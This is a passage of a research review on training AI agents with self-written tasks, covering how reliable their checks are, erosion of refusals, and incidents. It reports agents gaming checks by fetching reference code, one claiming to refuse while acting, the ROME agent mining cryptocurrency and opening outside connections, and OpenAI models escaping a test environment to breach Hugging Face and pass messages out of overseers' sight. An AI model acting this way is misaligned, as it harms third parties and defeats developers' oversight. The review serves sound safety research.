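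The paper's main text gives a sample size of 50 rollouts for each way of making tasks, but an appendix gives 200 for each and a total of 8 hours of work. With 200, the upper limit would fall from about 6% to 1.5%. However, 50 is more likely to be right. Four sets of 50 also total 200, which would allow 2.4 minutes per rollout, while four sets of 200 would allow only 36 seconds to read a whole conversation and the code of its check.

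The labeller could see the reward and the check while judging each rollout, which may have influenced its decision. Also, a single clean rollout is weak evidence that the task's check is sound. If a solver can fool a check in one attempt out of ten, a single labelled rollout will miss the problem 90% of the time. In training, each task gets about 15 rollouts, so the probability that at least one of them fools the check is 79%.

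The labelled rollouts also came from the model before training, so they are much weaker evidence about online training, where the model can find new loopholes as it changes.

### Side effects that a check can miss

The labeller counted a rollout as a true positive if the agent completed the task and earned the reward, whatever else it did, so finding no false positives doesn't rule out side effects.

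Suppose Maria Lopez wants to exchange the black lamp in order #W101 for a white one. The solver makes the exchange correctly, but then cancels order #W102, the kettle, which she wanted to keep. The verification function fetches only order #W101, finds the right status, items and payment method, and returns success. Training then makes every action in the rollout more likely, including the cancellation. A labeller following the study's definitions would record this result as a true positive.

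The program already has what it needs for a whole-database comparison like the one in *τ-bench*. It could run the example solution on a fresh copy of the database, save the result, and compare the solver's database with it.

However, a full comparison accepts only one outcome. If Maria had no preference between the white lamp and the green one, the program would reject whichever one wasn't in the example solution. To avoid this, the instruction would have to specify every such detail, and missing details are already the main fault in the self-written tasks.

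Explorer-Zero's comparison is narrower, because in AppWorld Liu and colleagues compare only applications that the task mentions and that changed in the proposer's run. Suppose the task is to create a playlist of four songs. A solver that also deleted another playlist would fail the final comparison because the music application would no longer match, but one that also sent a friend money through the payment application would pass.

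Partial credit also lets a solver earn the full reward of 1 from its subtasks even if it fails the final comparison. For example, it could complete every subtask and finish the playlist, but then delete a different playlist.

AppWorld's own tests are stricter. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough*, they inspect the final state and check for unexpected modifications. Explorer-Zero's published scores come from these tests, so a solver that learned to make stray payments should score lower. This is somewhat reassuring, but an overall success rate doesn't show how many failures involved an unrequested change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training checks measure whether a task is completed, not whether it is safe or appropriate. For use outside benchmarks, they recommend limits on what the agent may do and human oversight of important actions.

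Another approach is to list the authorised changes, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does for office tasks. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent should not change a linked internal ticket. On tasks designed to prompt this kind of extra help, 11.0% of runs included an unauthorised change. A proposer that writes failure cases about wrong items and wrong payment methods would be unlikely to write one about such a change.

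Writing the list also takes judgement. Three outside annotators reviewed a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them. The majority agreed with the benchmark's list on 72 of those 78. On other changes, the annotators reached no majority. So even people who set out to define what an agent may do sometimes disagree, and a proposer would have to make the same decisions for every task it writes.

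A check that relies on the agent's own account can also miss unsafe actions. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine models from six families repeat tasks in simulated business software and compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for an advisory board's approval before making a change. Every family made the change without approval in some runs, and one family did so while declaring that it had refused. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded the runs with a claimed refusal as safe.

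The damage was also irregular, and no model damaged the database in every run of any task. When one of the models used to develop the test damaged the database in some runs of a task, a single run of that task showed no damage 80% of the time. A developer who inspects one run per task could easily approve a check that rewards harmful changes in later runs.

### How well stronger models write checks

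Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so its mistakes may be weak evidence about checks written by current models. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models in a system, also called Veritas, where a coding agent writes a program to check a task. In the main experiments, the agent used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The agent could see the task and the starting environment, but not a reference solution or anyone's attempt.

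Veritas gives the agent three kinds of help. First, it states exactly what evidence the check will receive and tells the agent to trust the final database over the conversation. Second, it supplies a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, but only for tasks where the check has access to what the agent said and did. Third, it provides nine principles for writing checks, including that a check must reject an attempt that only claims success and accept a correct attempt that takes an unexpected form.

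In one task, a bank assistant has to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. One run had no such record, but the check that the coding agent wrote without the extra help accepted it because the conversation included the customer's date of birth. The Veritas check looked for the record and rejected the run.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the generated checks agreed with the benchmarks' official ones, after removing official verdicts that they had found to be wrong. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

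$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers counted a missing verdict as a wrong one, so a check that crashed lowered the score.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
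| τ²-bench | Customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 |

If half of all attempts are correct and the check passes half of them, a kappa of 0.79 means the verdicts agree about 89% of the time. This is good enough to be useful, but a solver would still learn from many wrong verdicts.

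A stronger model doesn't by itself make the checks reliable. The seven ordinary coding agents all used GLM-5.2, but their scores on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Extra information could also make the checks worse. When Veritas kept the evidence statement and the rule library but not the writing principles, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent added requirements that made the checks reject correct work.

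The most common error overall was rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. It rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of those the researchers had cut short or corrupted. Only 7 of 189 attempts received no verdict, so missing verdicts explain little of the low acceptance rate.

Strict checks should be less dangerous than lenient ones, but they can still produce a poor training set if the solver rarely succeeds. For example, if a check accepts 45% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and the solver is correct in 20 of 100 attempts, the check accepts 9 correct attempts and 8 wrong ones. Nearly half of the training examples are then wrong, even though the check is more likely to reject a correct attempt than to accept a wrong one.

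The Veritas results also provide little evidence about side effects. For the customer-service tasks, the researchers tested each check on an agent's run, on the same run without its last change to the database, and on an empty run. They didn't construct runs with an unwanted change added, which the kettle example would require. They left training a solver with the generated checks for future work, so it isn't known whether the errors would be easy to exploit.

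### Human-made checks fail too

Self-written checks may be no worse than the ones they replace. An agent could pass about 40% of the original Airline tasks by doing nothing, so Zhou and colleagues removed those tasks. Even when refusing is the right response, an assistant that never responds passes the same check as one that explains the rules and refuses.

The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 23 in which an agent could get full marks by doing nothing. They also made slightly wrong versions of each reference solution by leaving out a step or changing one detail. In 33 other tasks, the official check accepted at least one of these wrong versions. On average, it caught only 53% of them in those tasks.

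Checks for programming tasks have similar gaps. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. In another benchmark, an official check for a data-processing task gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".

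These official checks erred mainly by accepting wrong work, while the generated checks in the Veritas study erred mainly by rejecting correct work, which is usually less harmful in training. This weakens the claim that self-written checks are dangerous because a model wrote them. But people can inspect and repair a fixed benchmark, as they have with *τ-bench* and Terminal-Bench. Nobody reads all the checks when a model writes a new set of 800 tasks, and an unnoticed fault can affect every rollout of its task.

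Even a check that correctly recognises a solution can reward the wrong behaviour. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, trained coding agents to repair bugs in real software projects and used test programs to decide whether each repair worked. During training, some agents obtained the reference code instead of working out the repair. More thorough tests wouldn't have solved this problem, because the code obtained this way could be correct.

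He and colleagues responded by hiding the projects' history and restricting network access. They also recorded the rollouts and used AI agents to search them for suspicious behaviour, which is how they found several of the cases. They don't report how often the behaviour occurred, so the example shows only that it can happen during this kind of training.

The agents hadn't written these tasks or tests, so this supports the concern about tools but isn't evidence that self-set tasks cause reward hacking. A model that predicts a program's output without using tools has to work out the answer, while an agent with access to files and a network may be able to find the answer there. The developer has to control what the agent can reach as well as what the check accepts, whoever writes the task.

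### What self-written puzzles add

There seems to be no published case of a solver learning to exploit a check that the same model wrote for a tool task. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the hand-labelled rollouts came from before training and the Veritas study didn't train a solver. An experiment would need to label rewarded rollouts and their side effects throughout training to show whether such behaviour develops.

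The closest evidence comes from puzzles and concerns shared mistakes, not deliberate exploits. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7", then trained it on puzzles it wrote itself. Each puzzle consisted of a description in words, a program meant to match it, and an input. The solver saw the description and the input, and had to predict the result.

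For the list 3, 7 and 9, for example, two numbers are below 7 or equal to it if one reads "at most 7" correctly, whereas only one is below 7. That gives the wrong answer of 1:

- 3 counts under both readings.
- 7 counts only under the correct reading.
- 9 counts under neither.

The proposer's program makes the same mistake as the solver, so running it confirms the wrong answer. In the first round of one run, this happened in all 431 puzzles of this kind that the researchers could check.

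They compared this with two other ways of getting the answer.

| Source of the answer | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The proposer's program, for a puzzle described in words | The model answered correctly at most 3% of the time |
| A program written from the same description by a model without the misreading | The model answered correctly 23% to 58% of the time after three rounds |
| The program shown to the solver, in puzzles about how Python works | Two existing mistakes about Python fell from 61% and 41% of answers to between 4% and 19% |

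The last row resembles Absolute Zero's prediction puzzles, where the question is what a given program does. A model can get this wrong, but running the program gives the right answer. The first row is closer to a Code-as-Task, because the same model decides what the task's wording means and writes the code that checks answers against that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the example solution can contain the same mistake, and the task will then pass the filter.

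Chauhan and colleagues point out that their result for the proposer's own program was almost guaranteed, because they trained the model to write the mistake into its code. The result shows what happens when an instruction and its check are based on the same misunderstanding, but it doesn't measure how often that happens naturally.

An independent answer didn't always help, either. The researchers also taught the model to count positions in a list from zero, so that it treated the "first smallest" number as the second smallest. They trained only on puzzles that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts, but the solver made this mistake so consistently that it almost never gave the correct answer. Training therefore had almost nothing to reward, and in one run, six rounds of training hardly changed the solver's behavior.

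Asking the model for better test cases may not be enough. As training corrected the "at most" mistake, the model developed a new one that appeared when the limit wasn't in the list. The researchers asked the model with the planted misreading to write puzzles of this type, but it produced none among the 2,061 they could check, while the original model did so in 27% of cases. The examples used to plant the misreading may partly explain this gap, because the limit was always in the list. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a proposer asked for more varied failure cases will produce the ones it has been missing.

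Some puzzles lack reliable answers, so puzzles are not uniformly safe. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) scores some answers with tests supplied with the problem and others by a majority vote among the solver's attempts. By contrast, *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses software that proves whether a program meets a formal specification, and describes this as a "sound, non-exploitable training signal". The proof is only as useful as the specification, but the task has no separate natural-language instruction that the specification could contradict.

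Training the judge can introduce other problems. *V1* (2026) trains one model both to solve reasoning problems and to judge its own solutions. If the model gives obviously wrong answers, it can earn a high reward for judging them correctly. To prevent this, the method trains the judge only on pairs that include at least one correct solution. Selecting those pairs requires a trusted source of correct answers, which isn't available for requests the agent sets itself in the simulated shop.

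Explorer-Zero's saved final state is the nearest equivalent, for tool tasks, to running the program in a puzzle. But the proposer still has to describe that state in words, and if the description is wrong, the comparison with the saved state will reward the solver for something the instruction didn't ask for.

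## Does training on self-made tasks weaken safe behaviour?

A model can become less safe even if every check it trains on is sound. The solver earns rewards for completing self-set tasks and hardly ever for declining them, so training might make it less likely to refuse. Shao and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after self-training. The models included Absolute Zero models, which train on coding puzzles, and two agents: AgentGen, which learns to plan in generated environments, and SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

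### Puzzle-trained models

The four Absolute Zero models started from general and coding versions of Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues gave them harmful requests from HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). The safe rate is the share of replies that a judge model rated as safe. The coding versions also received 160 requests for malware from RedCode-Gen, and for these Shao and colleagues measured how often the models refused.

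| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

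Every score fell, and the safe rates fell by 7.4 points on average. The smallest drop was 8 of 300 replies and could be chance. But all four models also fell by at least 5.7 points on SALAD-Bench, which has too many requests for chance to explain drops that large.

However, a high safe rate can reflect incompetence as well as caution. On HEx-PHI, a reply counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so a clumsy attempt counted as safe. A model that gets better at following instructions can therefore score worse without becoming less cautious. All four starting models were base versions, which haven't had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so they may have had little trained caution to lose.

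The malware results are harder to explain away, because a reply counted as a refusal only if the model declined and wrote no code. The 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and 1 afterwards. Each request gave the model a Python function to complete and described the malware it should become. These requests look much like Absolute Zero puzzles, so the model may have answered them because it was trained to answer those puzzles.

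Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps. The safe rate on HarmBench fell gradually. They found nothing harmful in the puzzles and solutions from the coding model's self-play, so the model had not simply copied bad examples.

### A planning agent and a computer-use agent

AgentGen uses language models to write varied environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on rollouts of those tasks. Shao and colleagues tested an AgentGen agent that started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that had already had safety training. The agent was less safe than the starting model on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases in 349 interactive environments.

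SEAgent started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model that works from screenshots. A separate "tutor" model sets it increasingly difficult tasks based on what it can already do, so strictly speaking SEAgent doesn't write its own tasks. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 of the 492 cases in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The table shows how often SEAgent completed the unsafe action, according to a rule-based check.

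| Type of risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Web | 54.5% | 68.2% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Office software | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Code | 68.2% | 77.3% |
| Social media | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phishing emails | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| Accounts | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Total | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, but each category has about 14 cases, so the individual changes are unreliable. The two tests also don't seem to have counted the same cases. For multimedia, 60.0% fits 6 out of 10, while 91.7% fits 11 out of 12.

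In one case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but after training it no longer did. It opened an image editor, typed a caption, saved the file and reported success.

The phishing example is less convincing. Shao and colleagues write in their main text that the original agent avoided phishing pages and that training destroyed this awareness. But their appendix shows the original agent clicking on a text box on the fake page and then giving up, so it stayed safe because it failed. The trained agent was competent enough to go further, and clicked buttons leading to a malicious page.

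Greater competence probably explains part of the overall rise too. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose by 18 to 28 points in each of five applications, so it was completing far more tasks of all kinds. But GPT-4o also judged whether the agent *intended* to do something unsafe, even if it failed, and that measure worsened in most categories.

### Are agents worse off than puzzle solvers?

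These results don't show that agents lose more safety than puzzle solvers. SEAgent's unsafe completions rose by 15.8 points, about twice the average fall in the Absolute Zero models' safe rates. But the smaller coding model lost 30.7 points on malware refusals and only 7.0 on HarmBench, so which kind of training looks worse can depend on the benchmark.

The models also differed in size, earlier safety training and training method. Shao and colleagues didn't test the Self-Challenging Agent or include a matched model trained on human-written tasks. Safe behaviour also weakened after training on puzzles, which is evidence that tools aren't the only cause, but training on harmless tasks written by other people might have the same effect.

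### Harmless fine-tuning also erodes refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary agent training in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on existing sets of harmless examples, not on tasks the models had set themselves. One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Zhou and colleagues also used for the Self-Challenging Agent. The next table shows how the fine-tuned models responded to harmful tasks.

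| Model | Web tasks completed | Web tasks refused | Code tasks completed | Code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
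| Gemini-2.0-flash | Not tested | Not tested | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after training, so this can happen even when a model doesn't choose its own tasks. Fewer refusals and greater skill both contributed. The web percentages fit a set of 63 tasks, which would mean that Llama completed 15 before training and 39 afterwards, while its refusals fell from 20 to 5. The 15 fewer refusals can't explain all 24 extra completions, and the rest came from fewer failures. Qwen completed 27 more harmful web tasks even though it refused 6 more, so its increase came entirely from skill.

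Hahm and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. Every time the original Llama refused a harmful web task, it began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, it was much more likely to begin with words that start an action. The Self-Challenging Agent's shop tasks also reward action, so training on them might cause some loss of refusals too.

The training method also seems to matter. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions from the smaller Absolute Zero coding model's self-play and fine-tuned the original model to imitate them. Its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. The drop was therefore more than twice as large with imitation, although both methods used the same harmless material.

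This is worrying for the Self-Challenging Agent, whose main version also imitates successful rollouts. But all its examples come from the model before training, while many of the Absolute Zero solutions came from later, changed versions. A model may change less when it is trained to imitate its own current behaviour.

Models can become less safe without any training. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-480B notes from its earlier work on software problems, and its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that written guides to harmless procedures raised the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 10.3 points on average. Guides curated by experts raised it by 12.7 points, so self-made material is not the only kind that can have this effect.

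Other follow-up work has mostly not tested the training results. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures by self-evolving agents and 833 by unchanged ones, in 3,435 attempts each. The self-evolving agents also completed more of the later tasks (47.2% versus 35.7%). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) follows up Shao and colleagues' experiments on memory and tools, but not those on trained models.

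### Training that leaves safety intact

Reinforcement learning on existing tasks may weaken safe behaviour much less. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that training models with checkable rewards on mathematics and coding problems maintained or improved their safety across five sets of harmful prompts.

One of their models started from Qwen2.5-7B, as one of the Absolute Zero models did, and trained on existing mathematics problems, so it is the closest thing to the missing control. If training on existing problems leaves safety intact and training on self-set puzzles doesn't, the choice of tasks could be the reason. But the two models also trained on different subjects, and the two teams used different safety tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

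Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why safety might survive. They treat a model as choosing among possible approaches to a prompt. Approach $r$ succeeds with probability $g(r)$ and is safe with probability $s(r)$. Training rewards success and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each approach by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The probability of safe behaviour then changes by

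$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's approaches. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

In the simulated shop, the assistant's caution may affect its chance of success. Suppose it asks the customer to confirm in half its rollouts and acts immediately in the other half. Asking gives the simulated customer another chance to wander off topic, so the cautious rollouts succeed 40% of the time and the hasty ones 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy asks for confirmation in only 31% of rollouts. A puzzle about what a program returns doesn't involve this choice. In theory, then, tool tasks could be riskier because some of them reward acting without confirmation.

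The same theory can't explain the losses that Shao and colleagues found, because it treats each prompt separately. If a harmful request never comes up in training, no reply to it earns a reward, so the formula predicts no change in how the model responds to it. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so practice on harmless tasks can change how the model responds to harmful requests.

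### How to separate the causes

To compare self-set puzzles and tool tasks with human-written ones, researchers should train copies of a model that already refuses harmful requests, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They would need to use both imitation and reinforcement learning on each set of tasks, because the training method alone may account for much of any loss of safe behaviour. They would also need to give each copy the same amount of training.

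After training, researchers should count refusals, failures and harmful completions separately, so that they don't mistake a model's greater skill at carrying out harmful requests for a greater willingness to attempt them. They would need about 1,500 harmful requests, nearly four times as many as HarmBench contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the safe rate from 64% to 59%. They would also have to repeat each kind of training, since two runs on the same tasks can produce different models.

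If imitation weakened refusals by the same amount whoever wrote the tasks, the method would be to blame, not the choice of tasks.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment", the passage about outsmarting machines and humans, adds very little to this evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and they call for training that takes safety into account.

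The passage's talk of outsmarting other machines may also be just a grandiose description of the assignment, since Absolute Zero rewards the proposer for puzzles that the solver often gets wrong.

The reward depended only on the puzzles and answers the model produced, not on the content of its reasoning. Training could still have reinforced the passage if a rewarded puzzle followed it, but it would have reinforced any other wording in the same way. Shao and colleagues tested only the Qwen versions of Absolute Zero, so their results don't show whether the Llama model also became more willing to carry out harmful requests.

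### Restoring caution afterwards

A developer could train on self-made tasks first and then try to restore safe behaviour with further training. Shao and colleagues tried this with the general 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, using 1,000 pairs of better and worse replies from an existing safety dataset. The model's HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% it scored before self-play.

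They regard this as only a partial success. Self-play had reduced the model's safe replies by 18 out of 400, and the safety training recovered 13. But the remaining gap of 5 is too small to show that full recovery is impossible. The larger problem is that they reported results on only one benchmark, for the model whose safety on HarmBench had fallen least. They didn't try to restore the coding models' malware refusals or report whether the repaired model kept its gains in coding and mathematics.

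Hahm and colleagues tried a fix that needs no further training. When they made the fine-tuned Llama begin every reply with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then had another model propose opening phrases and kept those that best combined refusals of harmful tasks with success on ordinary ones. These phrases raised refusals by an average of 68% in web navigation and 45% in coding, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 2%. The fine-tuned models could evidently still distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they no longer acted on the difference.

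Self-play can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from 5,000 existing harmful goals and train one model both to write prompts that get around its safeguards and to resist those prompts.

### Training with hazards from the start

Another approach is to teach caution together with the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a system that trains a computer-use agent on ordinary tasks, tasks with a planted hazard, and refusals.

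Four language models build each ordinary task in turn. The first writes the instruction, the second creates the starting files, the third writes the verification function, and the fourth produces one correct final state and several plausible but incorrect ones. A program accepts the task only if the verification function gives no credit to the starting state, full credit to the correct final state, and less than full credit to every incorrect one. This is close to the Code-as-Task filter but adds a useful test of the starting state, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

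The system then makes a second, hazardous version of some of these tasks. The goal and the check stay the same, but the environment contains one of five hazards: a deceptive pop-up, a malicious on-screen instruction, a phishing page, an unrelated set of login details, or a note with harmful instructions added. In a phishing task, for example, the agent starts on an imitation of the official website and should type the real address into the browser. A detector checks after every action, and a rollout counts as unsafe if the agent ever triggers the hazard, even if it later undoes the damage.

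However, the detectors cover only the planted hazards, and the task checks ignore other side effects by design. In a spreadsheet example, Kang and colleagues changed some unrelated cells, and the check still gave full marks.

They generated 4,344 ordinary tasks and 914 hazardous ones. After filtering, they had 2,199 successful rollouts of ordinary tasks and 460 in which an agent avoided the hazard and finished the job. They added 81 refusals that people had selected. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on different mixtures of this data and tested it on two benchmarks. OSWorld has 361 ordinary computer tasks, and OS-BLIND has 300 tasks whose harmless-looking instructions lead to harm in context.

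| Training data | OSWorld, completed | OS-BLIND, harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary and hazardous tasks | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three kinds | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

Most of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals, which made up only 3% of the training examples. Without them, the agent avoided harm in 13.0% of cases, compared with 66.3% when it trained on all three kinds of example. The hazardous twins raised this score much less, but they helped the agent stay useful. When Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals, success on ordinary tasks fell by 6.5 points.

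Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the OS-BLIND score counts an agent as avoiding harm whether it finds a safe route, refuses or fails. The score is therefore not a rate of safe completion, and a score of 66.3% may include many harmless-looking tasks that the agent abandoned.

Training on ordinary tasks alone didn't make the agent less safe, but its safety score was only 5%, so it had almost no room to fall. The final stage is more informative, because by then the agent had learned to avoid harm in about two-thirds of the tests. Kang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on more ordinary tasks, with no hazards or refusals. Its success on OSWorld rose by 4.45 points, and its avoidance of harm fell by 2 points, or 6 cases out of 300.

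This suggests that training on machine-written tool tasks does not necessarily destroy caution a model has already learned. But models other than the agent wrote those tasks, and the stage lasted at most 100 rounds of 32 rollouts, so longer training might weaken that caution more.

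## Do agents take unrequested actions while training?

While a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent took actions that reached computers outside its simulated environment. Resetting the environment can't undo such actions.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an open-source agent that works mainly on software projects, started suspicious network activity on its own during training. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining. ROME's developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, they compared the alert times with records of the agent's rollouts. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with rollouts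 in which ROME was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed ROME starting these actions itself.

In one case, ROME opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company, which could have allowed remote access to the server. It also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

A verification function would probably miss side effects like these, because testing whether a program works doesn't involve checking network traffic. The team saw no sign of them in the training curves either. It discovered them through a firewall that wasn't designed to supervise agents but was there to protect the company's cloud.

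The incident is weaker evidence about what caused the actions. The team attributes them to reinforcement learning and calls them "instrumental side effects", or steps that serve some further aim. But it doesn't identify the aim, report how many rollouts were involved, or compare ROME with the same model before reinforcement learning. ROME had already been trained on a vast amount of code and on rollouts by stronger models, so it may have learned the behaviour from them.

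If mining earned no reward, it is also unclear why training would encourage it. A side effect that doesn't change an agent's chance of passing should stay about as common as it was, unless it tends to accompany something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation of this with a very simple policy, a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions, trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, but a separate trait that tended to accompany that quality also became more common. Similarly, if ROME solved more tasks when it explored its machine boldly, training would have made bold exploration more common, and occasional mining along with it. This is only a possible explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it on ROME.

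ROME also wasn't choosing its own tasks. Other agents built many of them. One agent turned drafts based on real software projects into tasks with tests, and another reviewed the results. For reinforcement learning, the team used tasks from experts and a sample of the agent-built tasks, each checked by people. The team kept about 2,000 of some 60,000 candidates. The case is therefore relevant to combining tools with reinforcement learning, not to self-set tasks in particular.

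The human checks wouldn't have prevented the incident, because an annotator who confirms that a task's tests match its instruction still can't foresee that an agent will start mining while it works. A developer who used human-written tasks instead would presumably face the same risk, which counts against the view that the main danger is agents choosing their own tasks.

### Could a puzzle solver do the same?

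A puzzle solver could do something similar if its code ran on a machine with network access. In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes programs, and so does the solver in induction puzzles. Zhao and colleagues ban certain packages because puzzle code can do harm. Disconnecting the machine from the network prevents any program from contacting an outside computer, while a list of banned packages stops only what its writer thought of.

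The puzzle solver still has much less opportunity to take unrequested actions. It submits an answer and receives a score, while an agent like ROME can run a command, read the error message and try something else, many times in one rollout. That feedback would greatly help an agent trying to get out of its environment.

Not every tool gives an agent this opportunity. A retail agent limited to 15 named tools can cancel the wrong order, but it can't open a network connection because none of its tools does that. The Self-Challenging Agent calls the tools by writing Python, so what else it could do depends on how its developers restricted the Python. The risk of incidents like ROME's depends less on whether a model trains on puzzles or tool tasks than on whether it can run its own code, over many steps, on a machine with network access.

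Puzzles may even run behind weaker barriers than some tool-use tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that DeepSeek uses to run code during training. Short programming exercises, the nearest equivalent to Absolute Zero's puzzles, run in ready-made containers, which are isolated workspaces that share the core of the operating system with others on the same machine. The system reuses these containers and makes only a "best-effort" clean-up after each task. Security and computer-use tasks typically run in virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly. Running the short exercises in reused containers saves time and memory, and is reasonable if the exercises are harmless.

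### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was running internal tests of the models' hacking ability and had turned off certain safeguards for them. The models also attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company describes their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

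There were warnings before the breach. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that agents had been using a shared internal service as a message board. They used it so heavily that it failed in early July, but the people in charge of repairing it didn't know about the messages. Some agents objected to parts of the work on ethical grounds, and other agents continued it in their place.

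These were evaluations, not training, and the models hadn't set the tasks. The incident is still relevant because the agents broke in to look for solutions to the tests, whereas ROME's mining did not serve its task. If an agent did the same in training and a stolen solution passed the check, the reward would directly strengthen the behaviour.

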